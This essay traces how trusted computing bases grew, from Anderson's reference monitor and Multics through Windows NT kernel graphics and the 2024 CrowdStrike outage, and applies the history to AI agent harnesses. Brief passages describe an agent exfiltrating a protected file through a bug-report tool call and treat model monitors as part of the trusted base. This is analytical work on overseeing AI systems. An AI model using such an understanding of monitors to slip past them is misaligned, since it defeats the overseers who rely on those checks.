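# How trusted computing bases grew, and what that history predicts for AI agent software

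## What a trusted computing base is and how its size is measured

A trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, software and configuration in a computer system whose failure could break a stated security policy. A security policy is a rule about who may read, change or use something, such as "only the payroll office may see salaries". Parts of the system outside the TCB can fail or be taken over by an attacker without breaking the policy. The idea came from American military computing in the 1970s, when the Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. Designers of operating systems, web browsers and hypervisors (software that divides one machine among several isolated virtual machines) have since used it.

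Almost all of those designers wanted a small TCB, because people can check only so much code, but most of their TCBs grew anyway. In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Someone again has to work out how much of that software must work correctly for the agent to stay within its limits, and whether that amount is likely to stay small.

### Trusted and trustworthy

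In computer security, a "trusted" component is one whose failure can hurt you, so the word is not the compliment it is in everyday speech. In *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, Lampson (1990) counts a component as trusted if it has to work for the system to meet its specification, whether or not it does work. A household trusts its internet router in this sense even if nobody has updated it for six years.

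A component is trustworthy when there is reason to expect that it will not fail. Schneider (2007) defines a trustworthy system as one that does everything its users expect and nothing else, and that comes with a "compelling basis" for believing so. Engineers call this kind of confidence assurance, which Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering* defines as an estimate of how likely a system is not to fail in a particular way. (James Anderson, who wrote the 1972 study discussed below, is a different person.) Gollmann's *Why Trust is Bad for Security* concludes that "trust" is a dangerous word because its technical meanings sometimes contradict one another.

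Lampson points out that if a component is in the TCB, so is every component it depends on. His example of a well-contained TCB is a lift. The software that schedules several lifts may be very complicated, but safety depends only on a simple brake that stops the car whenever it exceeds a fixed speed. The brake does not depend on the scheduler. If an engineer later rewired the brake to take its speed reading from the scheduling computer, the scheduler would become part of the TCB even though its code had not grown.

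### A TCB exists only relative to a policy

Take the rule "this file must not leave the machine" and an ordinary office laptop. For the rule to hold, all of the following have to behave:

- the processor, memory, disk and network card, with the firmware on each
- the operating system's kernel, meaning the part that runs with full hardware privilege, and every driver loaded into it
- every program running under an account that can read the file, which usually takes in the browser, the mail client, the backup tool and whatever extensions the text editor has picked up
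- the configuration: file permissions, firewall rules, the list of folders that the backup tool copies to the cloud
- the update mechanism of each of these programs, since an update can replace any of them

Security also depends on people. An administrator can change the settings, a vendor's employee can sign a bad update, and the user can photograph the screen. Lampson treats these people as trusted parts of the larger system, but outside the TCB itself.

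The list is so long because of the programs. On many systems, any program a user runs can open everything the user can open, and most programs can also reach the network. The laptop lacks confinement, Saltzer and Schroeder's term in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* for letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that the program cannot release it.

Which components are trusted depends on the rule, or policy, that the system must enforce. A failed power supply can't make the file leave the computer, so the power supply is outside the trusted part if the rule is only that the file must not leave. It is inside if the file must always be available, and the browser's ability to delete the file then matters instead of its ability to upload it. A claim that a system "has a TCB of 10,000 lines" is therefore incomplete without the policy.

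### The reference monitor

The case for keeping the trusted part small goes back to a study for the US Air Force. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, took as the threat a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run programs on a shared machine. The proposed defence was a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by a program to data, to a device or to another program against a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements:

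- Nobody can tamper with the mechanism.
- It runs on every access, without exception.
- It is small enough that people can analyse and test it, and can be sure that the analysis and tests are complete.

The mechanism must be small enough to verify because all security rests on it. If nobody can establish that its code works in every case, there is no basis for certifying the system. If the check has to be suspended for some group of programs, the TCB grows, because Anderson's rule makes those programs part of the security apparatus and requires them to be tamper-proof and small too.

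Anderson used GCOS III, the operating system of the Honeywell 635 computer, as an example of a system that failed to meet the requirements for a reference monitor. The hardware had a bounds register that kept each user's program inside its own memory. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran in a state that switched the bounds check off, so the check did not cover every access. GCOS III could not itself serve as the reference monitor because, with its supporting software, it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse completely. It was also open to tampering, as several successful penetration exercises had shown. Anderson thought that a similar criticism applied to every other system then on sale, and looked instead to designs such as Multics, a time-sharing system whose hardware already checked each memory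 reference.

The study also warned that a compiler with a hidden trap door can insert a flaw into a program whose source is clean, so Anderson wanted compilers and linkers to be certified or their output to be checked independently. Almost no published line counts of TCBs include the compiler.

A security kernel is the hardware and software that implement a reference monitor. Anderson used the term for the software alone, but later writers mostly include the hardware. A security kernel differs from the kernel of an ordinary operating system, which does many jobs besides checking access.

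Three years after Anderson, Saltzer and Schroeder gave a more general argument for smallness. The first of their eight design principles, "economy of mechanism", is to keep a design as simple and small as possible. They thought it applied especially to protection, because protection errors are hard to notice. Somebody will notice if a spreadsheet adds up a column wrongly, but normal use does little to expose an access check that lets through requests it should refuse, because normal users don't make improper requests. Finding such errors takes something like line-by-line inspection, which is only practical for a small design.

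### Kernels and the programs they exempt

Security kernels were meant to hold all the critical code in one place, but some of it ended up outside the kernel. *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979) already defined the TCB as all of an operating system's access control mechanisms, including both the security kernel and the services that "trusted processes" provided outside it. Trusted processes are programs that the kernel permits to break its rules. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) explained why every real system seemed to need trusted processes.

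His simplest case is a print spooler on a military system. To keep secrets from leaking downward, the kernel does not let a program write to anything classified lower than itself. The spooler has to read everyone's print files, so it runs at the highest classification. It should delete an unclassified file after printing it, but deletion counts as writing, so the kernel forbids it. The designers have to exempt the spooler from the rule, or used files will pile up. In KSOS, a security kernel of the period, the exempt programs also included the dump and restore utilities and parts of the network interface.

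The ACCAT Guard, a more awkward case, passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one, and a human officer had to approve each message going down. Its builders based it on KSOS, which allows information to flow only upward. All the downward traffic, the part that needed guarding, therefore ran through trusted processes that bypassed the kernel's restriction. Rushby quotes a report that verifying these processes consumed "far more resources than originally planned".

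Rushby argued that once a system has trusted processes, a proof about the kernel no longer covers the whole system. The kernel and the trusted processes have to be verified together, and the formal models of the day did not define what that combined proof should show. He blamed the idea that one central kernel should impose one policy on everything. He proposed that the kernel should only keep components apart, and that each critical component should enforce the rules specific to its own job. In *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems* (1984), he described security kernels themselves as tending to be large, complex and unstructured.

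Nibaldi noted that designers could have put the trusted processes' services inside the kernel, and that they kept them separate only to make verification easier. Moving a service out of the kernel and then exempting it from the kernel's rules makes the kernel smaller but leaves the TCB about as large as before. The TCB shrinks only if the service also loses its privileges. A footnote in Nibaldi's specification discourages putting software with no security role in the TCB but allows it for the sake of performance. This pressure to enlarge the TCB recurs throughout its history.

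### What the Orange Book asked for

The US Department of Defense (1985) turned these ideas into a grading scheme, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, better known as the Orange Book. Its classes ran from D (minimal protection) to A1. Only the two highest, B3 and A1, concern the size of the trusted computing base.

For class B3, developers had to put significant engineering effort into minimising the TCB's complexity and excluding modules that were not critical to protection. A testing team examined the design documents, source code and object code, and the system passed only if the team found no design flaws and no more than a few correctable implementation flaws. Class A1 required no additional features. B3 already required a formal mathematical model of the security policy, and A1 added a formal specification of the TCB's design and a demonstration that the specification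 agreed with the model, using formal methods where tools existed. Developers could still argue informally that the code matched the specification, so an A1 rating did not mean that the code had been proven correct. Honeywell's SCOMP was the first system to earn an A1 rating, and *Trusted software verification*, a case study of its trusted programs, notes that most verification research until then had dealt with kernels.

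The Orange Book set no limit in lines of code for either class. The Department of Defense now interpreted Anderson's "small enough" as sufficiently simple organisation and complexity. It also wanted to grade ordinary commercial systems, most of which had no security kernel, so it accepted that a TCB might be the entire system. It put such systems in the lower classes because it reasoned that confidence is harder to gain as the amount of code in the TCB increases. This was probably a sensible compromise for a procurement standard, but it meant that a vendor could get a certificate in a lower class however large its TCB was.

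### Ways of measuring size

Four measures are in common use, and they can disagree about the same system.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Source lines | Text that a reviewer would have to read | Compilers, firmware and outside libraries; settings; how difficult each line is |
| Bytes | What the machine loads, including linked libraries | The difference between code and plain data; it also shifts with compiler options |
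| Privileged interfaces | Ways for untrusted code to call into the trusted part, such as system calls | How much code sits behind each call; one call may have hundreds of sub-commands |
| Parties trusted | Companies, maintainers and key holders who can change the trusted part | How much code each party supplies, and how carefully |

Source lines are the usual measure, mainly because anyone can count them. A line count can understate or overstate the size of a trusted computing base. For example, it overstates the size when it includes an operating system's drivers for thousands of devices, since a given laptop loads only a few dozen. Line counts are also a poor measure when a language model does a security job, because a few hundred lines of code may load a model file of many gigabytes that no reviewer can read line by line.

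A change can improve one measure and worsen another. A team that replaces 5,000 lines of its own parser with an outside library has fewer lines to maintain but one more party to trust. A team that splits a large privileged component in two may halve the privileged lines but add an interface that attackers can probe. None of the four measures is informative if it is applied to the whole program instead of its trusted part. A browser can double in length while its trusted part stays the same size, if all the new code runs without privileges. A small release can also enlarge the trusted part by giving an existing module access to something sensitive.

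### Why size matters: an illustrative calculation

If trusted code had one security flaw per 2,000 lines (a figure invented for illustration), a TCB of 10,000 lines would start with 5 flaws and one of 1,000,000 lines with 500. If review and testing then removed 90% of the flaws, the small TCB would have 0.5 left on average and the large one 50.

An attacker may need only one flaw, so the chance that none remains matters. If the remaining flaws occur independently, that chance is e raised to minus their expected number, which is e^−0.5, or about 61%, for the small TCB and e^−50, or about 2 in 10^22, for the large one. To give the large TCB the same 61% chance, reviewers would have to remove 99.9% of its flaws instead of 90%, in a hundred times as much code.

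Real defect densities vary a lot, and small systems don't always have lower ones. A small kernel concentrates the hard parts, such as interrupts and memory management, so each line may be riskier than a line of routine code. Old code that many people have attacked and repaired tends to have fewer defects than new code, and some languages rule out whole classes of error. However, large systems have more modules that can interact in unplanned ways, and reviewers with a fixed budget spend less time on each line. Some flaws are also out of attackers' reach. The calculation therefore helps show why a hundredfold difference in size matters, but it can't predict how many vulnerabilities a particular product has.

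### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software that lets it act. The harness runs a loop in which it sends text to the model, reads the reply and carries out the requested actions. It also keeps the memory and the permission settings. A tool router connects the harness to outside services and often holds the passwords or access tokens for them. A monitor checks proposed or completed actions and can flag or block them. Suppose a user on the laptop above asks a coding agent to report a bug. The model produces a structured request to call a tool named "create issue", with a title and a body. The harness parses the request, checks it against the user's permission settings and shows it to the monitor, which lets it pass. The harness then passes the request to the router, which attaches the stored token for the bug tracker and sends the request over the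 internet. The tracker's reply returns through the router to the harness, which adds it to the text that the model reads next. If the model pasted the protected file into the body of the report, the file has left the machine. The harness and the router are in the TCB for that rule because they run under an account that can read the file and reach the network. The monitor is also in the TCB if anyone relies on it to catch the paste. If the model is hosted on someone else's servers, the file left the machine earlier, when the harness first sent it to the model to read.

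## Multics and the first security kernels, 1965–1991

Anderson had looked to Multics as a base for a reference monitor, and between 1974 and 1976 engineers tried to make its trusted part small enough to audit. MIT, General Electric and Bell Labs had started Multics in the mid-1960s as a "computer utility", a large machine that many customers would pay to use, some of them with conflicting interests. Karger and Schell, former members of the Multics team who later tested the system for the US Air Force, wrote in their 2002 paper *Thirty Years Later* that security was therefore a goal from the beginning.

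Some other time-sharing systems of the period did not protect users from each other. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer recalls the Q-32, an experimental IBM machine in Santa Monica with no protected memory and no privileged instructions. When space ran short, Schaefer and a couple of colleagues ran their program CANCER, which took over the operating system and repacked other people's programs on the storage drums to make room for their own. The staff later wrote programs to watch particular users, who found ways to abort or replace those programs.

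### Rings and what ran in ring 0

Conventional machines gave software two levels of privilege, one for the operating system and one for everything else. Multics had eight, which its designers pictured as concentric rings numbered from 0, the most privileged, to 7, the least. The extra levels let designers separate layers within the supervisor (their name for the core of the operating system) and within users' own programs.

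Multics kept every file and program in a segment, a block of memory with its own permissions. When a program first asked for a segment, ring 0 looked up the user on the segment's access control list and wrote the resulting permissions into a table. From then on, the processor checked the table at each reference to the segment. The first Multics processor, the 645, had no hardware support for rings, so ring 0 kept eight tables for each running program, one per ring. It switched tables whenever the program called into a different ring. The 645's successor, the 6180, handled rings in hardware.

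Most of the supervisor managed files, memory and the processor. Ring 0 also contained the dynamic linker, which connects a running program to the library routines it calls, and code for networks, terminals and starting the machine. *Final Report of the Multics Kernel Design Project* (Schroeder, Clark and colleagues, 1977) counts 44,000 lines of source code in ring 0, with about 1,200 entry points, 157 of which user programs could call. It adds 10,000 lines for the Answering Service, which ran outside ring 0 but checked passwords at login. It defines the kernel as every program that implements or affects access control, which is close to the software part of a TCB. This kernel had 54,000 lines, and perhaps a hundred or more programmers had worked on it.

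### The Air Force evaluation

The Air Force ran separate computers for different levels of classified material, or laboriously cleared a machine before changing its level. Anderson's panel thought this might cost an extra $100 million a year. The Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon wanted to serve users with Secret and Top Secret clearances on one Multics machine. Honeywell, by then the system's supplier, at first declined to strengthen Multics because it considered the system secure enough. Karger and Schell, both Air Force officers at the time, tried to show that it was not. Using less than half of one person's time, they aimed to find one weakness in each of the hardware, the software and the operating procedures.

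To test the hardware, they wrote a program called the "subverter", which ran once a minute and tried something the processor should refuse or handle safely. In 1,100 hours, no security component failed. But the tests revealed a sequence of instructions that made the 645 skip its access check. If an "execute" instruction was at certain locations in one segment and pointed to an instruction at the start of a second, that instruction could read or write a third segment without permission. The design called for a check on every access, as Anderson required, but Honeywell told them informally that its engineers had introduced the error in a maintenance change at MIT and then copied it to every other site.

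The software search found three flaws, though Karger and Schell call it neither exhaustive nor systematic. One concern was "master mode", in which the 645 made no access checks. The original design confined master-mode code to ring 0, but on the 645 some of it ran in the users' ring, where its programmers had to anticipate every harmful argument a caller might pass. Over the whole exercise, the two officers altered access permissions, changed the identity under which a program ran and got into the password file. They debugged their attacks on an Air Force machine in Rome, New York, before using them at MIT, where they erased the evidence by altering the dates on modified files.

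They also planted a trap door in the development system at MIT, which was harmless unless one instruction was changed. Honeywell then unwittingly shipped it to the Pentagon. Their 1974 report hinted at it, but nobody found it until about a year later, when auditors at General Motors noticed an odd error message. A customer's TCB therefore included the supplier's development machine. Recompiling Multics from source might not help, because a compiler trap door of the kind Anderson feared could also copy itself into each new version of the compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, later built such a compiler and described it in his 1984 Turing Award lecture.

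The two officers judged Multics much better than its contemporaries and good enough for a site where every user had at least a Secret clearance. They thought it needed rebuilding around a security kernel before open use. Honeywell did add classification labels and checks, and shipped them to all customers. In 1985 the enhanced system earned a B2 rating, one class below the lowest that required a minimal TCB.

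### Halving the kernel

The project to rebuild Multics began in 1974. MIT tested ways to simplify the supervisor while other groups wrote formal specifications. Schroeder and colleagues estimated that the changes together could remove 28,000 of the kernel's 54,000 lines.

| Change | Lines saved | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Move the dynamic linker out | 2,000 | Trial version |
| Move file-name handling out | 1,000 | Trial version |
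| Remove trust from most of the Answering Service | 9,000 | Trial version |
| Move most network and terminal code out | 6,000 | Estimate |
| Do part of start-up in an ordinary user process | 2,000 | Estimate |
| Rewrite assembly language in PL/I, a high-level language | 8,000 | Extrapolation from experiments |

The change in the last row, rewriting assembly code in PL/I, would make the kernel easier to read without removing any function. Experiments suggested that it slightly more than halved the number of source lines but more than doubled the number of machine instructions, so an auditor would have less source code to read even though the kernel would grow in bytes. Without the rewriting, the saving falls to 20,000 lines, or 37%.

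The linker was a good candidate for removal from the kernel because it did a job for the user. It accounted for only 4% of the kernel's lines but 11% of the entry points that user programs could call. The code for file names shrank to a quarter of its former size when it was moved out, because much of its complexity had come from being in the kernel. The design of the network code affected how much the kernel would grow in the future. The old design needed another handler in the kernel for each additional network, but most of the trusted code in the new design did not depend on the network.

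Moving code out of the kernel was sometimes awkward. Users were not supposed to learn the names in directories closed to them, but they could open a file deep inside such a directory if the file's own access control list allowed it. The old supervisor searched the whole path itself and returned either "file found" or "no access". Once the search ran outside the kernel, the kernel had to return a plausible identifier for any name in a closed directory, even one that did not exist, and reveal nothing until the user tried to open the final file. Schroeder and colleagues called this solution "elegant, if unsatisfying".

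Multics did not charge for pages that contained only zeros, so the kernel had to inspect each page's contents before removing it from memory. Reading an empty page could also change the accounting records, so a read might leak information across a protection boundary.

The team had hoped for a larger reduction. Much of what remained, such as memory management, had to stay in the kernel, and the redesign mainly removed connections between its parts. The layers of the old supervisor depended on each other in loops, although from a distance each seemed to use only those beneath it. For example, the code that added a page to a file had to find which directory's storage quota applied, so low-level memory code relied on data belonging to higher layers. Nobody can establish that one module in a loop is correct before establishing that the others are. The team designed a structure without loops,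 which would let auditors work through the kernel one module at a time, a benefit that a line count does not measure.

The reduced kernel would still have had about 26,000 lines. Turning Multics into a plain file-storage machine, with no user programming, would have cut it by another 15–25%. The effect on speed was mostly small. The trial Answering Service ran about 3% slower and the file-name code ran somewhat faster, but the new memory manager was slower, partly because of the move to PL/I. The team never finished testing its two-level scheduler, so the measurements did not fully support its conclusion that a secure system "need have no performance penalty".

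Karger and Schell write that the order to stop came in August 1976, when Air Force Systems Command ended the service's computer security work; Schroeder and colleagues write that the project was suspended in October. Neither account attributes the decision to a technical failure. Karger and Schell, who had recommended the project, describe it as successful so far, cheap by military standards and popular with users in all three services. Engineers had also been trying to reduce ring 0 while all of Multics was under continuous development, according to a report archived on Multicians, a website on the system's history. Honeywell never restructured Multics around the new kernel.

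### A disputed comparison with Linux

In their 2002 paper, Karger and Schell compared the Multics supervisor with SELinux, an addition to Linux from the US National Security Agency that enforces stricter access rules. In 1973, Multics's ring 0 occupied about 628K bytes of code and read-only data, which people then considered very large. A colleague at IBM estimated the SELinux module, with its example policy, at 1,767K bytes, more than 2.5 times the size of ring 0 without counting the Linux kernel. Karger and Schell called the numbers "quite inexact" and offered them as a warning about complexity.

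In *Comments on "Multics security, thirty years later"* (2002), readers of the Linux news site LWN argued over the figures. One pointed out that the two machines had different instruction sets, so the same program might take up different amounts of space on each. Another noted that a Multics byte had 9 bits instead of 8. If Karger and Schell had not allowed for this, the Multics figure should be 628 × 9/8, or 706.5K modern bytes, which lowers the ratio only from 2.8 to 2.5. The same reader thought that Multics had needed more memory-management code because its hardware handled less of that task, which would make its small size more impressive.

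A reader who had worked on Multics at MIT from 1979 to 1984 raised a more serious objection. The reader agreed that ring 0 took about 700K but said that the supervisor code in rings 1 and 2 was "huge", and that Multics as a whole was much larger than a Linux kernel. Schroeder and colleagues had also found a good deal of trusted code outside ring 0. The Answering Service alone had 23% as many lines as ring 0.

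The two figures measure different things. The Multics figure covers a whole supervisor but leaves out trusted code in other rings, while the SELinux figure covers one module and its rules but leaves out the kernel the module depends on, so neither is the size of a TCB. The comparison still shows that a security addition to Linux, with a sample set of rules, could take up more space than an entire supervisor that auditors had already found too large.

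Byte counts also don't show how prone code is to security bugs. Karger and Schell found essentially no buffer overflows in the published history of Multics security problems. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes past the end of the space set aside for some data, and attackers can often use it to take control. PL/I, the main language of Multics, required programmers to state a maximum length for each string, and the hardware could prevent data from being executed as instructions. C, the language of Linux, doesn't require a maximum length for strings.

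### KSOS and Scomp

After Multics, the Defense Department backed kernels for smaller machines. Walker's *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* described the programme from inside the department in 1980. Its main project was KSOS, whose trusted processes Rushby later criticised. KSOS was meant to be a production-quality, Unix-compatible system for the widely installed PDP-11/70. Ford Aerospace and TRW each produced a design between August 1977 and April 1978. Ford won the contract to build the system, which was due to be completed in autumn 1980.

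KSOS had a small kernel that handled the security decisions and, above it, an "emulator" that provided the Unix system calls so that existing programs could run unchanged. Errors in the emulator might break a program but should not let it read data above its clearance, so only the kernel and the trusted processes would need close examination.

How small that kernel could be depended partly on the hardware. On the PDP-11, devices could write directly to memory without passing through the processor's access checks. A faulty or malicious device driver could overwrite anything, so KSOS had to include every driver in its trusted kernel. Honeywell avoided this problem in Scomp, which grew out of a 1975 Air Force effort to design a secure communications processor. Honeywell added a "Security Protection Module" to its Level 6 minicomputer to check a device's access to memory in the same way as a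 program's. Drivers could then run outside the kernel, although the module was an additional piece of hardware that had to be trusted.

To gain assurance, the builders wrote a detailed specification for each module, then tried to show that it met the security policy and that the code matched it. Walker rated both steps as high risks and the compiler as a moderate one. Verifying a compiler was still beyond the state of the art, so builders had to rely on testing it. He considered hardware a low risk except where it enforced security, and the Air Force had found a flaw in that part of the 645. Scomp's builders completed this work for its A1 rating.

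### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation tried to bring A1 assurance to customers of its popular VAX computers. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* (Karger, Zurko and colleagues, 1990) described the design. The kernel was a hypervisor that controlled what the virtual machines on one VAX could share. Each virtual machine ran one of Digital's ordinary operating systems, VMS or ULTRIX-32, with its usual programs. For the rule that a Secret machine must not leak to an unclassified one, the TCB could exclude all of VMS, but it still included the hardware and the microcode, the low-level program inside the processor.

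The VAX/SVS developers followed strict procedures for verification and for controlling changes to the code. The kernel ran well enough that they did much of their own work in virtual machines on top of it. Digital cancelled the project in 1990, before selling it, mainly for commercial reasons. Few customers were ready to buy, and US export controls on systems of this grade limited sales abroad. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) still draws useful engineering lessons from the project's access control, layering, minimisation and assurance work. Karger and Schell also count the project as a demonstration that a full commercial operating system can run on a kernel designed for class A1 and remain compatible with existing applications.

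### Why so few people bought them

Vendors blamed the small market on buyers who would not pay for high assurance, and customers answered that nobody had offered it in a mainstream product. Karger and Schell, who report both complaints, also describe how selling security as an option held it back. Honeywell shipped its security enhancements to every Multics customer, so application developers had to make their programs work with them. Other vendors sold secure versions of their systems separately. Many developers did not know these versions existed, so a customer who bought one could find that applications did not work properly.

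Strict policies could also frustrate users. Schaefer worked with ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system used at the Pentagon during the Vietnam War. It gave each new file a classification high enough to cover everything its author had opened in that session, and only people with access to all of those files could open it. Users often closed a file and found that they had locked out everyone else, or even themselves. A smaller and better-verified kernel enforcing the same policy would have frustrated them just as much.

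A few highly assured kernels did reach users. GEMSOS, a commercial kernel for x86 processors, earned an A1 rating. Karger and Schell report that it was used successfully on the open internet to manage the security of virtual private networks, which carry protected traffic over shared lines. Schell helped design GEMSOS, so he had an interest in its reputation, but government evaluators gave it the rating. Managing the security of these networks was a much narrower job than running a general-purpose computer, and users had less reason to ask for new features in the trusted part.

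## Windows and Linux: how graphics, drivers and security products entered the kernel

Unlike GEMSOS, which did one narrow job, Windows and Linux had to support almost everything, including games, thousands of kinds of hardware and other companies' security software. Their developers put much of the code for this into the kernel, where it can read and write all of the machine's memory. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) counts all such code as part of the TCB because it can bypass any security check.

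### Graphics in Windows NT 4.0

Windows NT, which Microsoft first released in 1993, kept its file systems, network protocols and memory management in the kernel, but managed windows and graphics in a separate process outside the kernel, the Win32 server. To draw something, a program put a request in a block of shared memory, and a waiting thread in the server carried it out. In NT 4.0 (1996), Microsoft moved the window manager, the graphics library (GDI) and the whole of each graphics driver into the kernel.

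Microsoft moved graphics into the kernel for speed. Before the change, each request to the server required a switch to another process and back. Microsoft's *MS Windows NT Kernel-mode User and GDI White Paper*, which explained the change to customers, says this took 60–70 microseconds on a 100 MHz Pentium, while a call into the kernel took 4–5. *Performance and Memory*, a page of the NT 4.0 documentation, gives nearly the same figures for a slightly slower Pentium. After the change, PowerPoint displayed its slides 15–20% faster, and a pinball game that had been "virtually unplayable" on NT 3.51 ran about as well as on Windows 95. The change also saved between 256 kilobytes and 1 megabyte of memory, depending on how many programs were open.

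Microsoft's engineers had tuned the old design for three years and thought it had reached its limit. But 65 microseconds on that processor is about 6,500 cycles, and Biggs and colleagues give 500–800 cycles for a round trip between processes on L4, a microkernel (a kernel that keeps only basic mechanisms in privileged mode) from 1993. The comparison is rough, because the processors differ and Microsoft may have counted more work in its figure. Still, it suggests that much of the delay came from the way NT passed messages, and that a separate graphics process could have been much faster.

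Microsoft also expected users to see little of the gain, because it predicted that NT 4.0's new Windows 95-style desktop would use up most of the time and memory saved. Customers got a richer desktop at about the same speed as before, and the graphics code stayed in the kernel.

How much the TCB grew depends on the policy it has to enforce. Microsoft argued that the move would not reduce reliability, because NT 3.51 already shut itself down if the Win32 server failed. If the policy is that the machine must keep running, Microsoft was right, since the graphics code was in the TCB both before and after the move. The server was also a specially privileged process, so an attacker who controlled it could already do a lot of damage. But Microsoft acknowledged that graphics code and drivers could now write directly into other parts of the kernel. An attacker who found a flaw in the old server still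 had a barrier to cross before controlling the kernel, and NT 4.0 removed that barrier.

The white paper was mostly about badly behaved programs, with little about hostile ones. Microsoft pointed out that applications still could not write to kernel memory, but they could pass the kernel fonts, images and window messages, all of which its graphics code had to process correctly. Some of that code came from hardware manufacturers. Microsoft told customers that an experienced developer could adapt a graphics driver to the new design in "a few short hours". This was good for compatibility, but gave little indication of how carefully anyone would review the adapted driver.

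Microsoft also said that the move would not affect NT's evaluation at class C2 of the Orange Book. This offered little reassurance, because the Orange Book required a minimal TCB only at classes B3 and A1.

### The flaws that followed

The kernel's window and graphics code, in a file named win32k.sys, became a regular target for attackers. In 2010 Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, used a flaw in how win32k.sys handled keyboard layouts to gain full control of machines. A year later the spying program Duqu arrived in Word documents that contained a malformed font. Windows parsed fonts in the kernel, so opening one of these documents ran the attacker's code there.

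In April 2011 a single Microsoft security bulletin fixed 30 flaws in win32k. The researcher Tarjei Mandt had found many of them by studying callbacks, in which the window manager pauses an operation to run some of the application's code. A hostile application could use that pause to destroy the window the kernel was working on. When the kernel resumed, it used memory that no longer held a window. Some of these mistakes would have existed in the old Win32 server too, but the move to the kernel made them more useful to an attacker.

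Microsoft has since moved some of this code back out. Windows Vista split display drivers into a smaller part in the kernel and a larger part outside it. It also stopped accepting kernel-mode printer drivers, which NT 4.0 had introduced. In Windows 10, Microsoft moved font parsing into a sandboxed process with few permissions. Since Windows 8, a program has been able to give up all access to win32k, though this only suits programs that don't draw their own windows. The window manager is still in the kernel thirty years after NT 4.0.

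### Why security products wanted to be in the kernel

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), which the company published after its software crashed millions of PCs, gives three reasons why security products run code in the kernel. A kernel driver can see every new process and every file written to disk. It can stop a malicious process or file before it does any harm. It also loads early in start-up, before malware that runs as an ordinary program can act.

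Anderson required a reference monitor to check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to analyse completely. Running inside the kernel makes the first two requirements easier for a security product to meet. The third is much harder for a commercial product that has to recognise new attacks every week.

CrowdStrike's Falcon handles the new attacks by separating its program from its detection rules. The program on each PC, which the company calls the sensor, changes with each release. Between releases, CrowdStrike sends out "channel files", which contain patterns for the sensor to look for. A part of the sensor called the Content Interpreter reads the patterns and compares them with activity on the machine. This lets the company respond to a new attack without changing any kernel code.

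### The failure of July 2024

The crash began with a mismatch that had gone unnoticed for five months.

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor that could detect attacks through named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. A definition file stated that each pattern of this type had 21 fields. The sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.
2. CrowdStrike's tests did not expose the mismatch, because every test pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter never had to look at the missing value. The first patterns sent to customers had the same wildcard.
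3. On 19 July, the company sent out a new version of Channel File 291 with two more patterns. One required a specific match in the 21st field. A checking program, the Content Validator, approved the file because it relied on the definition that promised 21 values.
4. The next time Windows notified the sensor of communication between programs, the interpreter looked for the 21st entry in a list of 20. It did not check the length of the list, so it read past the end.
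5. The read caused a memory fault. Windows would normally close an application that did this. The interpreter was running in a kernel driver, so Windows stopped the whole machine.

Because the driver loaded early, many PCs crashed again each time they restarted, and someone had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines, hospitals and banks relied on many of them. By the evening of 29 July, about 99% of the sensors were online again.

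CrowdStrike has since added several ordinary precautions, each of which would have prevented or limited the crash. It added a check on the length of the list, tests with a real value in every field, and staged releases, which send an update to a small group of machines first. Before July 2024 the company had not staged this kind of update, so one bad file could reach customers worldwide at about the same time.

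*Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) attributes the CrowdStrike crash to a faulty kernel driver update. CrowdStrike says, correctly, that the file was configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver". Microsoft's certification programme tests each new sensor release with the channel files that exist at that time, so the sensor was certified but the new file was not. A count of the driver's source lines would have been the same the day before the crash and the day after. Configuration belongs in the TCB because it can crash the kernel even when the driver's code hasn't changed.

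Customers bought Falcon to make their computers safer, and it did stop attacks. But a hospital that installed it also came to depend on CrowdStrike's definition file, validator and release procedure for its computers to start. Placing a monitor inside the TCB enlarges the TCB. The same is true of a model reviewer, a language model that approves an AI agent's actions, if the agent's safety depends on that approval. The monitor may well be worth adding, but to find out, a buyer has to compare the attacks it stops with the new failures it makes possible. Before July 2024, few buyers seem to have given much thought to those failures.

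### Moving security products out of the Windows kernel

Microsoft had already tried to limit outside code in the kernel in 2005, when it introduced a protection for 64-bit Windows, nicknamed PatchGuard, that stopped other software from modifying the kernel. The following year, Symantec and McAfee complained that PatchGuard shut out their products while Microsoft prepared to compete with them, and European regulators took an interest. After the CrowdStrike failure, Microsoft met security companies in September 2024 and began work on a replacement for their drivers. Cimpanu reports that Microsoft involved the major companies in the design so that nobody could accuse it of favouring its own product, Defender.

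The result, the Windows endpoint security platform, became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* explains that a security product can now run as an ordinary process and receive notifications from Windows about files, processes, the registry (the Windows settings database) and other internal system objects. The product can also have Windows block particular actions. If a product or one of its rules causes trouble during start-up, Windows has recovery mechanisms intended to get the machine running again.

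At the launch, eight products had release dates. Bitdefender's free antivirus and Sophos Endpoint were due by the end of 2026. ESET's product was due in February 2027, Falcon and a preview of Defender in the first quarter of that year, and products from SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI in the first half.

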